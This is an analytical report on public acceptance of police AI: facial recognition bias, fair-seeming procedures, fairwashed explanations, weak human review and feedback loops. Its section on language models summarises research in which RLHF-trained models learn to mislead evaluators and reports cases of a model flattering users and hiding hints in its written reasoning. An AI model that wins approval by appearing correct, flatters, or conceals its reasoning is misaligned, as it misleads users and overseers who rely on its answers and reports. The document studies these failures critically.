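The public does want safeguards. In June 2026 the polling company Public First questioned 1,041 adults in Greater London for the Police Foundation, a think tank (Walkden 2026, *New Polling for the Police Foundation*). In the poll, 56% thought the police should use AI only to assist officers, with important decisions left to humans, and only 6% would ban it entirely (Public First 2026, *Polling Headlines*). But people who want an officer to decide may not know whether one does, and Chen and colleagues' participants saw even a minimal review as fair.

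### Unequal trust

In the Home Office survey, white respondents were more likely than others to support police facial recognition, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Black respondents were also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about the technology, so their opposition doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity. Asian respondents were more likely to have never heard of it. People from ethnic minorities more often said they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area where police were using live facial recognition.

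The Home Office warns that other differences between the groups may explain these patterns. It gives no breakdown by ethnicity and trust together, which is needed to tell whether Black respondents opposed the technology because they trusted the police less. The sample included only 207 Black respondents, even after the researchers deliberately recruited more people from minorities. The department also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups, which can bring out reasons that a short questionnaire misses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) lists both the survey and the dialogue among the evidence behind its planned statute.

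The Metropolitan Police's 2022–23 survey, published on the London Datastore, found that 80% of people supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals. Support was 5 points below that average among Black Londoners, 22 points below among LGBT+ Londoners, and 7 points above among Asian Londoners. For finding people who were a risk to themselves, the gap for Black Londoners was one point. Support for the technology was about 25 points lower among people who disagreed that the force was an organisation they could trust.

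Ethnicity looks less important in Public First's more recent poll, in which 50% of white Londoners trusted the Metropolitan Police, compared with 46% of Londoners from ethnic minorities. The gap between parties was much larger, with 62% of Labour voters but only 31% of Green voters trusting the force. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) concludes that trust now divides Londoners more by politics than by income, age or ethnicity. But if Black and Asian Londoners differ on trust in the way they differed on facial recognition, their answers would partly cancel out in the single figure for ethnic minorities.

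We can estimate the effect of unequal trust on acceptance from the Home Office table. Suppose that in one community 80% of people trust the police somewhat and 20% do not trust them very much, while in another the figures are 30% and 70%. If people at each level of trust answer as they did in the survey, 67% of the first community will support facial recognition and 54% of the second. This 13-point gap would appear whether the software made equally many mistakes in both communities or made nearly all of them in the first.

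Trust is only part of the explanation in London too. Public First found that 81% of Londoners supported the police adopting new technology. At most about half trusted the force, so at least three in ten supported the technology without saying they trusted the police. Support also depended on how the question was worded. Only 33% supported police use of AI in general and 40% opposed it, but at least 60% supported almost every specific use. The exceptions were predicting which individuals will offend, supporting judges' decisions and replacing staff.

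The Police Foundation also held focus groups with 36 Londoners, who were more comfortable with number-plate recognition, CCTV and drones than with live facial recognition because they understood those technologies better or were used to them. In time, people may get used to facial recognition too, whether or not they learn how often it is wrong.

### When people learn more

Opinions based on so little knowledge should be easy to change, and there is some evidence that they are. In a study by Hobson and colleagues, people who read a single story about a police algorithm supported police algorithms slightly more than people who read a story about an officer. They were most supportive when the algorithm in the story had succeeded.

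Information about AI can also lower trust. In 2025, researchers ran a factorial experiment, which varies several features of a story at once, on government use of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Stories about gains in efficiency raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control over government. When the stories emphasized structural risks, such as whether people could challenge a decision, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The researchers call this pattern "failure-by-success" because early gains from AI can hide longer-term damage to democratic legitimacy.

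This seems to conflict with the indifference to expertise that Schiff and colleagues found. The difference may be because the structural risks concerned people's own power over decisions, while expertise sounds like an internal matter for the agency. That would fit Pósch's suggestion that fair treatment works by giving people a sense of personal power. It would also mean that a police force could keep public trust by advertising what it gains from AI and saying little about how to challenge it. But the experiment covered three areas of government, so the effect on trust in the police alone may differ.

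Public concern about errors also depends on how pollsters ask. When the Home Office offered a list of possible concerns about facial recognition, 49% chose false identification but only 20% chose bias. In a 2026 poll of Londoners by the polling company Opinium, half saw a risk of racial bias and two-thirds worried that errors could lead to innocent people being arrested. Jaffer (2026), who reported these results in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, notes that a company selling face verification paid for the poll. Despite these concerns, 70% supported some police use, though more than half of Londoners wanted it only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

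These percentages are weak evidence of how well the systems work. Jaffer also reported that British Transport Police had run live facial recognition at London stations for six months without any alert leading to a confirmed match. The force said it had set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people. Its officers made 13 arrests during the deployments, none because of a face match, but a passenger who saw an arrest beside the cameras could easily have concluded that they worked.

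Errors can also affect people who don't object to the technology. According to Liberty, a human rights organisation cited in a committee letter published by the UK Parliament, software that police forces use is, at certain settings, 100 times more likely to produce a false match for an Asian face than for a white one. That figure may not apply to the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which Asian Londoners supported more than the average Londoner did in the force's own survey. Nationally, Asian people were among the most likely never to have heard of police facial recognition.

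## Can a fair-looking process win acceptance for a faulty system?

People who know nothing about a police system's errors may accept it because they trust the force. The process around the system can also persuade them, however often the system is wrong. They may take good treatment as a sign of good results, or believe an explanation that misdescribes the software. A human reviewer may reassure them while correcting few of its errors, and a language model may have learnt to sound right. All four can produce undeserved acceptance, which people would withdraw if they knew how the system performs.

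### Judging results by treatment

When a face match leads the police to stop a woman in the street, she can see whether the officer listens to her and explains himself, but not how often the software makes false matches or whom else it has flagged. Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos's "fairness heuristic theory" describes how people judge authorities when they lack such information. People have to let authorities make decisions that could harm them, so they want to know whether those authorities mean well. According to the theory, they judge by the process when they can't tell whether results are fair, and rely on results if they don't yet know the process.

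MacCoun reviewed the experiments behind the theory and found that having a voice affected people's judgements less when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, or when they learned the result before the process. *How do I judge my outcome* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) found that voice also mattered less when people knew what others had received. People whom the police stop hardly ever know how others have fared, so on this theory how officers treat them should matter a lot to their judgements.

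In the most troubling experiment in MacCoun's review, published by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in 1990, students did a simulated job and the experimenter decided how much work they had to do. Some students had no say. Others gave their opinion on a tentative workload, and the experimenter then moved it closer to what they wanted. He told a third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened and then calmly repeated his decision.

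Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest ratings for fairness. The experimenter told those who spoke afterwards that nothing would change, but they still thought the procedure was fairer, and felt they had more control, than students who had no say. Lind and colleagues warned that this effect was even more likely when an authority hid that people's views made no difference. A driver who explains himself after a face match is in much the same position as the students who spoke after the decision.

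MacCoun also describes settlement talks that stalled, even though the lawyers had agreed on terms, because the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story, and she accepted the settlement.

People can often reasonably infer a good result from a good process. A court that hears both sides probably makes fewer mistakes than one that hears neither, so a litigant who can't check the verdict has some reason to trust it. This reasoning fails when the treatment and the decision come from different sources. An officer's courtesy doesn't affect how accurately the software compares faces, so the woman he has stopped can't use it to judge whether the match was likely to be right.

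Direct evidence can also stop people from inferring that a fair process produced a fair outcome. In a 2001 study by Linda Skitka and David Houston, the fairness of a trial affected what participants thought of the verdict when the defendant's guilt was unclear. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. Someone whom police stop after mistaking her for another person has such evidence, because she knows who she is.

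In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) note that fair results matter more to people's satisfaction with a decision, while a fair process matters more to their opinion of the institution that made it. A woman who resents a mistaken stop could therefore still think well of the police force, which decides whether to keep using the software. MacCoun cautions that most tests of fairness heuristic theory took place in laboratories, and that nobody knows how often the conditions they created arise elsewhere.

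### When people see the result

If people rely on process because they can't see results, process should matter less once they can see them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a good idea of how much less. They recruited 590 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and told them that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who got its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker read how the company had built and used the algorithm, then saw a table of its error rates. In one version, the error rate was about 0.7% for white workers and between 5.8% and 14.1% for other racial groups. In the other, it was about 6% for every group.

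The workers then submitted their ID numbers and received a pass or fail result, which the researchers had chosen at random. Workers rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the rating.

| Change | Effect on the fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Failing instead of passing | −1.03 |
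| Unequal error rates instead of equal ones | −0.40 |
| Publishing details of the algorithm | −0.15 |
| Having staff consider each case | +0.09 |
| In-house computer scientists instead of an outside company | +0.13 |

The last three effects were small enough to be due to chance. Together, the descriptions of how the company built and used the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Workers' own results mattered most. On average, workers who passed under the biased algorithm rated it about 0.6 points fairer than workers who failed under the unbiased algorithm rated that one.

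This limits how much a good process can help a faulty system once people know their result, but it also suggests that a faulty system may be accepted without one. Most residents of a city are never falsely matched, so for them the software has produced a favorable result. If they react like the workers, many will think a biased system fair because it has not harmed them, even if they have seen its error rates.

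Some features of the process did change how workers reacted to bias. Bias lowered their ratings by a further 0.49 points when the company published details of the algorithm, so openness made a known fault more damaging. Bias lowered ratings by about one point less when the company's own computer scientists had built the algorithm than when an outside firm had. A police force that develops its own software might therefore get more forgiveness for the same errors. However, Wang and colleagues didn't vary voice or respect, and they tested how people react to a description of a process, which is weaker than going through one.

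### Explanations that persuade without being accurate

Many models are too complicated for anyone to read, so a common way to explain one is to find a short set of rules that gives nearly the same answers. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the model agree. An explanation can have high fidelity and still be wrong about how the model reaches its answers, because fidelity measures only whether the answers match.

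Suppose a model assesses 1,000 people, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority, and flags those 200 and nobody else. Because the police have stopped members of this minority more often, 90% of them have an earlier stop on record, compared with 5% of the other 800 people. The force's explanation is that the model flags people with an earlier stop. That rule would flag 180 people from the minority and 40 others. It gives the same result as the model for 940 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 94%. The explanation sounds like ordinary police work and doesn't mention ethnicity, which is the only thing the model uses.

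Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that fidelity can reach 100% in such a case if the acceptable fact tracks the forbidden one perfectly. To test whether people would believe such an explanation, they first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then trained a model on the records of about 32,000 defendants. It used race and gender and ignored the facts the students wanted.

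In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. The researchers told them that the explanations showed only correlations.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9% |
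| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students all judged the same model, and whether they trusted it depended almost entirely on whether they read the words "race" and "gender". Each percentage comes from only about ten students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

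The researchers had set out to mislead people, whereas a police force might simply use the most accurate explanation it could find. The most accurate explanation in the table, the one with all four facts, did put students off. But all three explanations had similar fidelity, so a developer who prefers a short, sensible-sounding one could choose a misleading one without noticing. Letting people ask questions may help, although someone the police have stopped has no tool for doing so. When the researchers gave the remaining six students a tool for exploring different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated people of different races, only one trusted the model.

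Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to produce misleading explanations automatically. (Fairwashing means making people believe that a model is fair when it isn't.) Their program searches for the list of rules with the lowest score on this formula:

score = (1 − β) × mismatch + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The mismatch is the share of cases in which the rules and the model disagree. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people for whom the rules make a given prediction, such as reoffending. λ penalizes long lists of rules, and β sets how much weight the program gives to apparent fairness. If β is 0, the program looks only for a short, faithful explanation. As β rises, the program allows more disagreement with the model to find rules that treat the groups more equally.

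Aïvodji and colleagues tried it on a model that predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years. The shares of Black and white people it predicted would reoffend differed by 17 percentage points, an unfairness of 0.17. The program found rules with an unfairness of 0.08 that still agreed with the model in 74.8% of cases. Another model, which predicted people's income from US census data, had an unfairness of 0.13. The program found rules with an unfairness of 0.06 that agreed with that model in 90.8% of cases.

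An auditor with access to the Florida model's decisions could catch the deception, because the rules gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. A person who receives an explanation of one decision can't, because that explanation only has to fit that decision and give fair-looking results for similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues looked for such explanations for 285 Black people in the Florida data and found one for every person, at least halving the apparent unfairness each time. Their study had no human participants, so it shows only that false explanations that look fair are easy to find. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment shows that people may believe them.

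A true explanation can also mislead people when an institution can choose among several. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, but not that she would also have got it if she belonged to the preferred group. She would then have no reason to contest the decision as discrimination.

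Police officers may be harder to persuade than law students, since Selten and colleagues found that explanations did not affect Dutch officers' trust. In the predictive-policing study *Even explanations will not help*, explanations that combined text and pictures did raise retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. No type of explanation helped retired officers or members of the public to trust the system only as much as it deserved.

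### A reviewer who mostly agrees

Police forces often answer doubts about AI by promising that an officer will check its output before anyone acts. This promise seems to reassure people. In the experiments on public decisions and on judges, people thought a human who mostly followed the machine, or reviewed its output only minimally, was about as fair as a human deciding alone. They had no information about how many mistakes the reviewer caught, so they were responding to the reviewer's presence.

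In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed the research on whether people can provide the oversight these policies require. He concluded that the vast majority of it shows that they can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility. He thinks the policies also do harm by making officials feel safe about adopting a flawed algorithm, and by reducing the pressure on the companies that sell it and the officials who buy it. For example, a company can blame a false match on the officer who approved it.

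Selten and colleagues found a problem other than automation bias, the usual explanation for weak review. They gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock AI system, some of which fitted an officer's professional judgement and some of which did not. The officers trusted and followed the system when it confirmed what they already thought, rather than following it blindly. Selten and colleagues see this partly as good news, since officers can use their judgement to reject bad advice. But officers may also reject good advice that contradicts their prejudices.

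Officers' sense of what is plausible also affects which mistakes get past them. Suppose face-matching software makes 100 false matches, 50 of young men and 50 of older women. Officers find the matches of young men plausible and reject only 10, but they reject 30 of the matches of older women. They then stop 40 young men and 20 older women by mistake. The force could truthfully announce that its officers had caught 40% of the errors, but their review would have led to twice as many mistaken stops of young men as of older women, even though the software was equally wrong about both groups.

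Live facial recognition makes independent review even harder, because the software can create the suspicion that the officer is supposed to check. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, studied Britain's two major police trials of the technology. They argue that officers' discretion shapes how the police use the software, which in turn shapes that discretion. Computer Weekly, summarising this and later research, explains that an officer who recognises a wanted person may have grounds to stop them, but with live facial recognition the software recognises the person first, so the officer is looking at someone an alert has already identified as a suspect.

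A serious objection to Green's conclusion is that an unreliable reviewer may be better than none. In the example above, 40 fewer people were mistakenly stopped. Poor review is a reason to drop human review only if the police would otherwise do something better, such as not using the software or setting a stricter threshold for a match. The public can't make this comparison when a force tells them only that there is a reviewer. A better interface doesn't look like a quick solution either. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that whether explanations help officers decide when to follow, reject or double-check a recommendation depends on the officer, the task and the organisation.

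### Software trained to win approval

People add explanations and reviewers to a finished system, but with language models, the pressure to seem right can be part of the training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This would teach the model to be correct if people could always recognise a correct answer, but when they can't, it also rewards answers that merely look correct.

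In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, then gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not at the tasks, although the researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone. After training, evaluators accepted wrong answers as right 24 percentage points more often on the questions and 18 points more often on the programs.

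They also trained models with a perfect reward, which credited an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. These models became more accurate, but people approved of their answers only slightly more, or even less. In the question-answering task, training did not reward good explanations, so the explanations were usually unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A police force that chose between two chatbots by asking users which they preferred might therefore pick the less accurate one.

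Commercial models have shown similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback. The same year, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and neither case involved the police.

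This mechanism applies to police systems that produce text for a person to believe or approve. A crime-reporting chatbot built on a language model could leave a burglary victim satisfied without recording the details an investigator needs, especially if its developers trained it on users' ratings. Software that drafts police reports could write a fluent account of something that didn't happen. The officer at the scene may notice, but a prosecutor who reads the report later has only the text. A model that summarises a long case file is riskier, because people use summaries to avoid reading the file.

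This mechanism mostly doesn't affect area forecasts, person risk scores, number-plate readers or face-matching software. Developers train these systems on records such as arrests, or on pairs of photographs of the same person, and not on whether a reader found the output convincing. The systems can still be wrong, for example because arrests are a poor measure of crime. The mechanism could still affect them indirectly if a force used a language model to write the reasons for a risk score, since those reasons might make the score seem better justified than it is.

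The main objection is that Wen and colleagues gave evaluators hard tasks and little time. An officer with body-camera footage and half an hour could check a draft report much better. Developers can also reward correct answers directly, which reduced the problem in the study. But that requires an answer key, and there often isn't one for what happened in a burglary or a street fight.

### Deception and honest reassurance

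Some authorities use fair treatment cynically. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who asked him how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. MacCoun compares such tactics to a con artists' trick that the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1952, in which the swindlers help their victim accept his loss so that he goes home quietly. In fairwashing, the software equivalent, someone who knows that a model is unfair chooses an explanation that hides it.

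A fair-looking process can win acceptance for a faulty system even when no one intends to deceive. An officer may politely repeat the reason the vendor supplied, a chief may believe that her officers check every match carefully, and a developer may think that users' good ratings show the chatbot is working. All three are sincere, but if the system is faulty, the people they reassure will be as wrong about it as if they had been deliberately deceived.

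Honest reassurance may even be more effective than dishonest reassurance, if O'Brien and Tyler are right that sincerity matters most to the public. An officer who believes in the software will probably seem more sincere than one who hides doubts about it. So judging officers' motives correctly would not protect the public from a faulty system.

The difference matters more for finding the fault. Someone who conceals a problem knows about it, so an internal test, an email or a former employee may reveal it. When nobody in the force knows about the fault, an investigator who looks for bad intentions will find none. MacCoun suggests that researchers study why authorities choose empty procedures, and separately compare what people believe about results with the results themselves. That comparison would expose a faulty system whether or not anyone had lied about it. But someone has to measure the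 errors, and a force that never does so can go on reassuring people in good faith.

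## What happened when faulty police systems ran under formal safeguards?

Even when someone measures a police system's errors, the public may not hear about them until much later. British ministers learned in October 2024 that the software police use for retrospective facial recognition was biased, but the Home Office did not publish the evidence until December 2025. In the meantime, police kept promising that trained people checked every match. Systems in Spain and the United States also ran for years under safeguards that did not catch their faults, while two British forces stopped using theirs sooner.

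### Face searches on the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs of people British police have detained. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to inspectorate figures reported in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software. The main safeguard was human review. The Home Office told the public in its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) that a trained operator reviews each possible match and an investigating officer then checks it again.

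The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. A high threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the right people. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this trade-off for the Home Office and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. To count false matches, they removed each volunteer's picture from the database and searched for the volunteer anyway, so any face the software returned was wrong.

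| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search was 100 times as likely to return a false match for an Asian volunteer as for a white one, which is consistent with the Liberty figure cited above. The exact ratio is unreliable because the margin of error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about four, but only because the software makes more false matches for everyone. The gap in false match rates between Black and white volunteers grows from about 5 percentage points at 0.80 to 39 at 0.70.

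These errors put at risk people in the database who look like the person in the CCTV image, and who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. Assuming that the people police search for have the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people they arrest, the laboratory calculated that at 0.70 Black women would be 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, although they are about 1% of arrests. White men are 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the wrong people.

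The laboratory also found that whom the police choose to search for could affect the list more than the algorithm's bias did. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers chose for face scans on a mobile device in 2025, compared with about 7% of the local population.

The real error rates are probably higher than in the test, because the database is about a hundred times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike, and CCTV pictures are usually worse than photographs of volunteers.

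### The argument over the threshold

The Home Office described the problem mildly. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test said that, at the setting police use, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office did not give the setting, and both it and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell journalists what it was. But the department also said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at this setting. In the laboratory's results, that is true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the software made many more mistakes about Black and Asian people.

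Police could have avoided most of the bias in their facial recognition searches. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, since the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and a month later the council reversed its decision.

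The forces' worry was reasonable, since a missed match could let a rapist go free. They needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than two correct matches in every hundred, so the fall from 56% to 14% suggests that most of the lost leads were false. But correct matches from blurred CCTV images may score lower, in which case the forces lost more real suspects than the laboratory figures imply. They could have settled this by following up a sample of the lost matches. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe give the number of lost leads, but not how many were correct.

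Other figures suggest that few searches identify anyone. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches by Scottish police, or 2%. Some of those searches were of a separate database of child abuse images, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 56%. According to CaraComp, 74% of searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026, so forces had not gone back to the stricter setting's 14%.

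### Who knew about the bias

There were warnings before 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022, a year after a software upgrade, found more false matches for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups. A newer version might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, and that the manufacturer says later versions are much less biased.

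According to a government statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, received the final report in April 2025 and had a version for publication that October. Forces were running more than 20,000 searches a month, so they ran roughly 300,000 between when ministers learned of the bias and when the report was published.

The Home Office surveyed public attitudes to facial recognition in January 2025, three months after ministers learned of the bias. Respondents did not know about it, and few chose bias when asked what worried them. Some of the support the survey recorded may therefore have been undeserved, although nobody has asked the same people again.

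Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not know about the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) said it had heard about the problem only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. Seven months after police chiefs had learned of the bias, Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the police inspectorate wanted forces to run more facial recognition searches.

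The ICO had also been auditing police forces. In August 2025 it reported on South Wales and Gwent, which use a different system, and gave a "high level of assurance" about how they governed it. The auditors looked at matters such as staff training, how long forces kept images and whether they had assessed the risks to privacy, but did not assess the technology in detail (ICO, 2025). An audit of this kind can give high assurance without measuring how often the software is wrong. A year later, the ICO had found mixed compliance across a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

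### The safeguard that nobody tested

When the Home Office published the results, it said that its manual safeguards had always been in place and reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. This may be true, but the laboratory had measured only the software's errors, so its test could not confirm the claim. The Home Office had not measured the errors in its operators' checks either.

The inspectorate's November 2026 report gives some reason for doubt. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and a few relied on it too heavily. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, officers had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which makes the results less reliable. Police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which put some people at risk of a false match. Inspectors found that the algorithm was still biased almost a year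 after the Home Office had announced a replacement.

Police told Wilding and Boffey's sources of no wrongful arrests from these searches, and forces had reported none by November 2025, according to the council's documents. This offers little reassurance, because CaraComp reports that the inspectors found police did not always log their use of the system. Someone questioned because of a false match might also never learn why officers came. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

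The Home Office found the fault through a test it commissioned itself, but the reassurance that people would check the matches made it easier to go on using the software afterwards. Police chiefs who believed that two people would catch every false match had less reason to accept a threshold that gave them fewer leads.

### Low risk in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén, a risk-scoring system the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire with the woman, and the software places her at one of five levels of risk, from negligible to extreme. A higher level brings more protection, such as frequent calls or police patrols near her home. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

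Spanish police use the VioGén software to assess the risk to women who report partner violence, and officers rarely raise the level it assigns. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases. That alone does not show automation bias, because officers would also agree that often with a system that was nearly always right. To tell automation bias from justified agreement, a researcher would need to know what happened to the women whose level officers changed, and to those whose level officers should have raised but did not.

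Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré described one such woman, Lobna Hemid, in the *New York Times* in 2024. She told police that her husband had beaten her, and answered 35 yes-or-no questions. The VioGén software rated her at low risk, and the police sent her home. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death. The reporters found that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In an official review of 98 such killings, the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

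Those figures are terrible, but they do not show that the score is useless. According to the same article, 83% of the women in the system's active cases were at the two lowest levels, compared with 56% of the women in the review of killings. If the two groups are comparable, a woman at one of the three higher levels was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman at one of the two lowest. The real difference in danger may be larger, because women at the higher levels had more protection. Most of the deaths could still occur at the two lowest levels because so many more women were there.

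The stronger criticism is that police almost always accepted the software's risk level, even though it was bound to be wrong sometimes. By the ministry's own figures, about 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm. Officers met these women and could have noticed what the questionnaire missed, and the rules allowed them to act on it. The ministry studied repeat attacks and revised the questionnaire several times, including a change in 2019 meant to identify women at risk of being killed. Eticas had no access to the system's data and relied on public figures and on interviews with women and lawyers, so it could not check how much those revisions helped.

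### Chicago's list

In 2013 Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List, a risk score that ranked people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The department presented it as a way to prevent violence. Officers and community workers visited some people near the top of the list at home, warned them of the danger they were in and offered them social services.

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the first version of the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after a shooting, since the police had given them little guidance about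 what else to do with it. The list also included only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year.

Chicago's police department replied that it had already replaced the version RAND tested. Software evaluations often face this problem, and the reply might have been a good one if the department had published a test of the new version. It did not, and the list grew to almost 400,000 people. In January 2020, Chicago's inspector general reviewed the programme and found unreliable scores, poor training, weak control over access to the data, and the use of arrests that had not led to a conviction. The police had stopped using the scores two months earlier, more than three years after RAND's evaluation.

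The home visits may have done some good for the people who received them. But those people could not tell from the warnings or offers of help that the ranking was poor, because they did not know who else was on the list or who had been left off.

### How area forecasts confirm themselves

The example of two districts with the same amount of drug crime showed how arrest records can skew a forecast. Patrols that follow the forecast also produce the next set of records, which the software counts as evidence that the forecast was right.

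How much the error grows depends on how the force allocates its patrols. Suppose it has 15 patrols, each of which makes 10 drug arrests a year wherever it goes. It starts with 10 patrols in the first district and 5 in the second, so it records 100 arrests and 50. If it allocates patrols in proportion to arrests, it will send 10 and 5 again the next year, and the error will persist without growing. If it instead moves one patrol each year to the district with more arrests, it will record 110 and 40 arrests the next year, then 120 and 30. After five years the second district will have no patrols and therefore no recorded drug crime.

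A small real difference in crime can also become a large difference in arrests. Suppose two districts start with equal patrols, but patrols in one find 10% more crime. If the force sets each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's arrests, the ratio of arrests between the districts rises by 10% a year. It reaches 2.6 to 1 after ten years and almost 11 to 1 after 25, although one district still has only 10% more crime than the other.

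In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled patrol decisions as draws from an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Ensign and colleagues proved that when one district has even slightly more crime, nearly all the balls eventually have its colour, and nearly every patrol goes there.

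Ensign and colleagues also found a correction, which is to give a discovered crime less weight in places where the software sends officers more often. If one district gets 90% of the patrols and the other 10%, a crime that officers find in the first should have one-ninth the weight of one they find in the second. With this change, the shares in their urn model settle at the true ratio of crime. Crimes that victims report are less of a problem, because a victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. They found that including such reports weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it.

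Kristian Lum and William Isaac had shown the effect with real police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied the published algorithm of PredPol, then the best-known company selling area forecasts, to drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. They also used a national health survey, which does not depend on where police patrol, to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the software would have sent officers mostly to poorer districts with few white residents. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested they used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac simulated extra arrests in the targeted places, the software rated crime there as even more likely.

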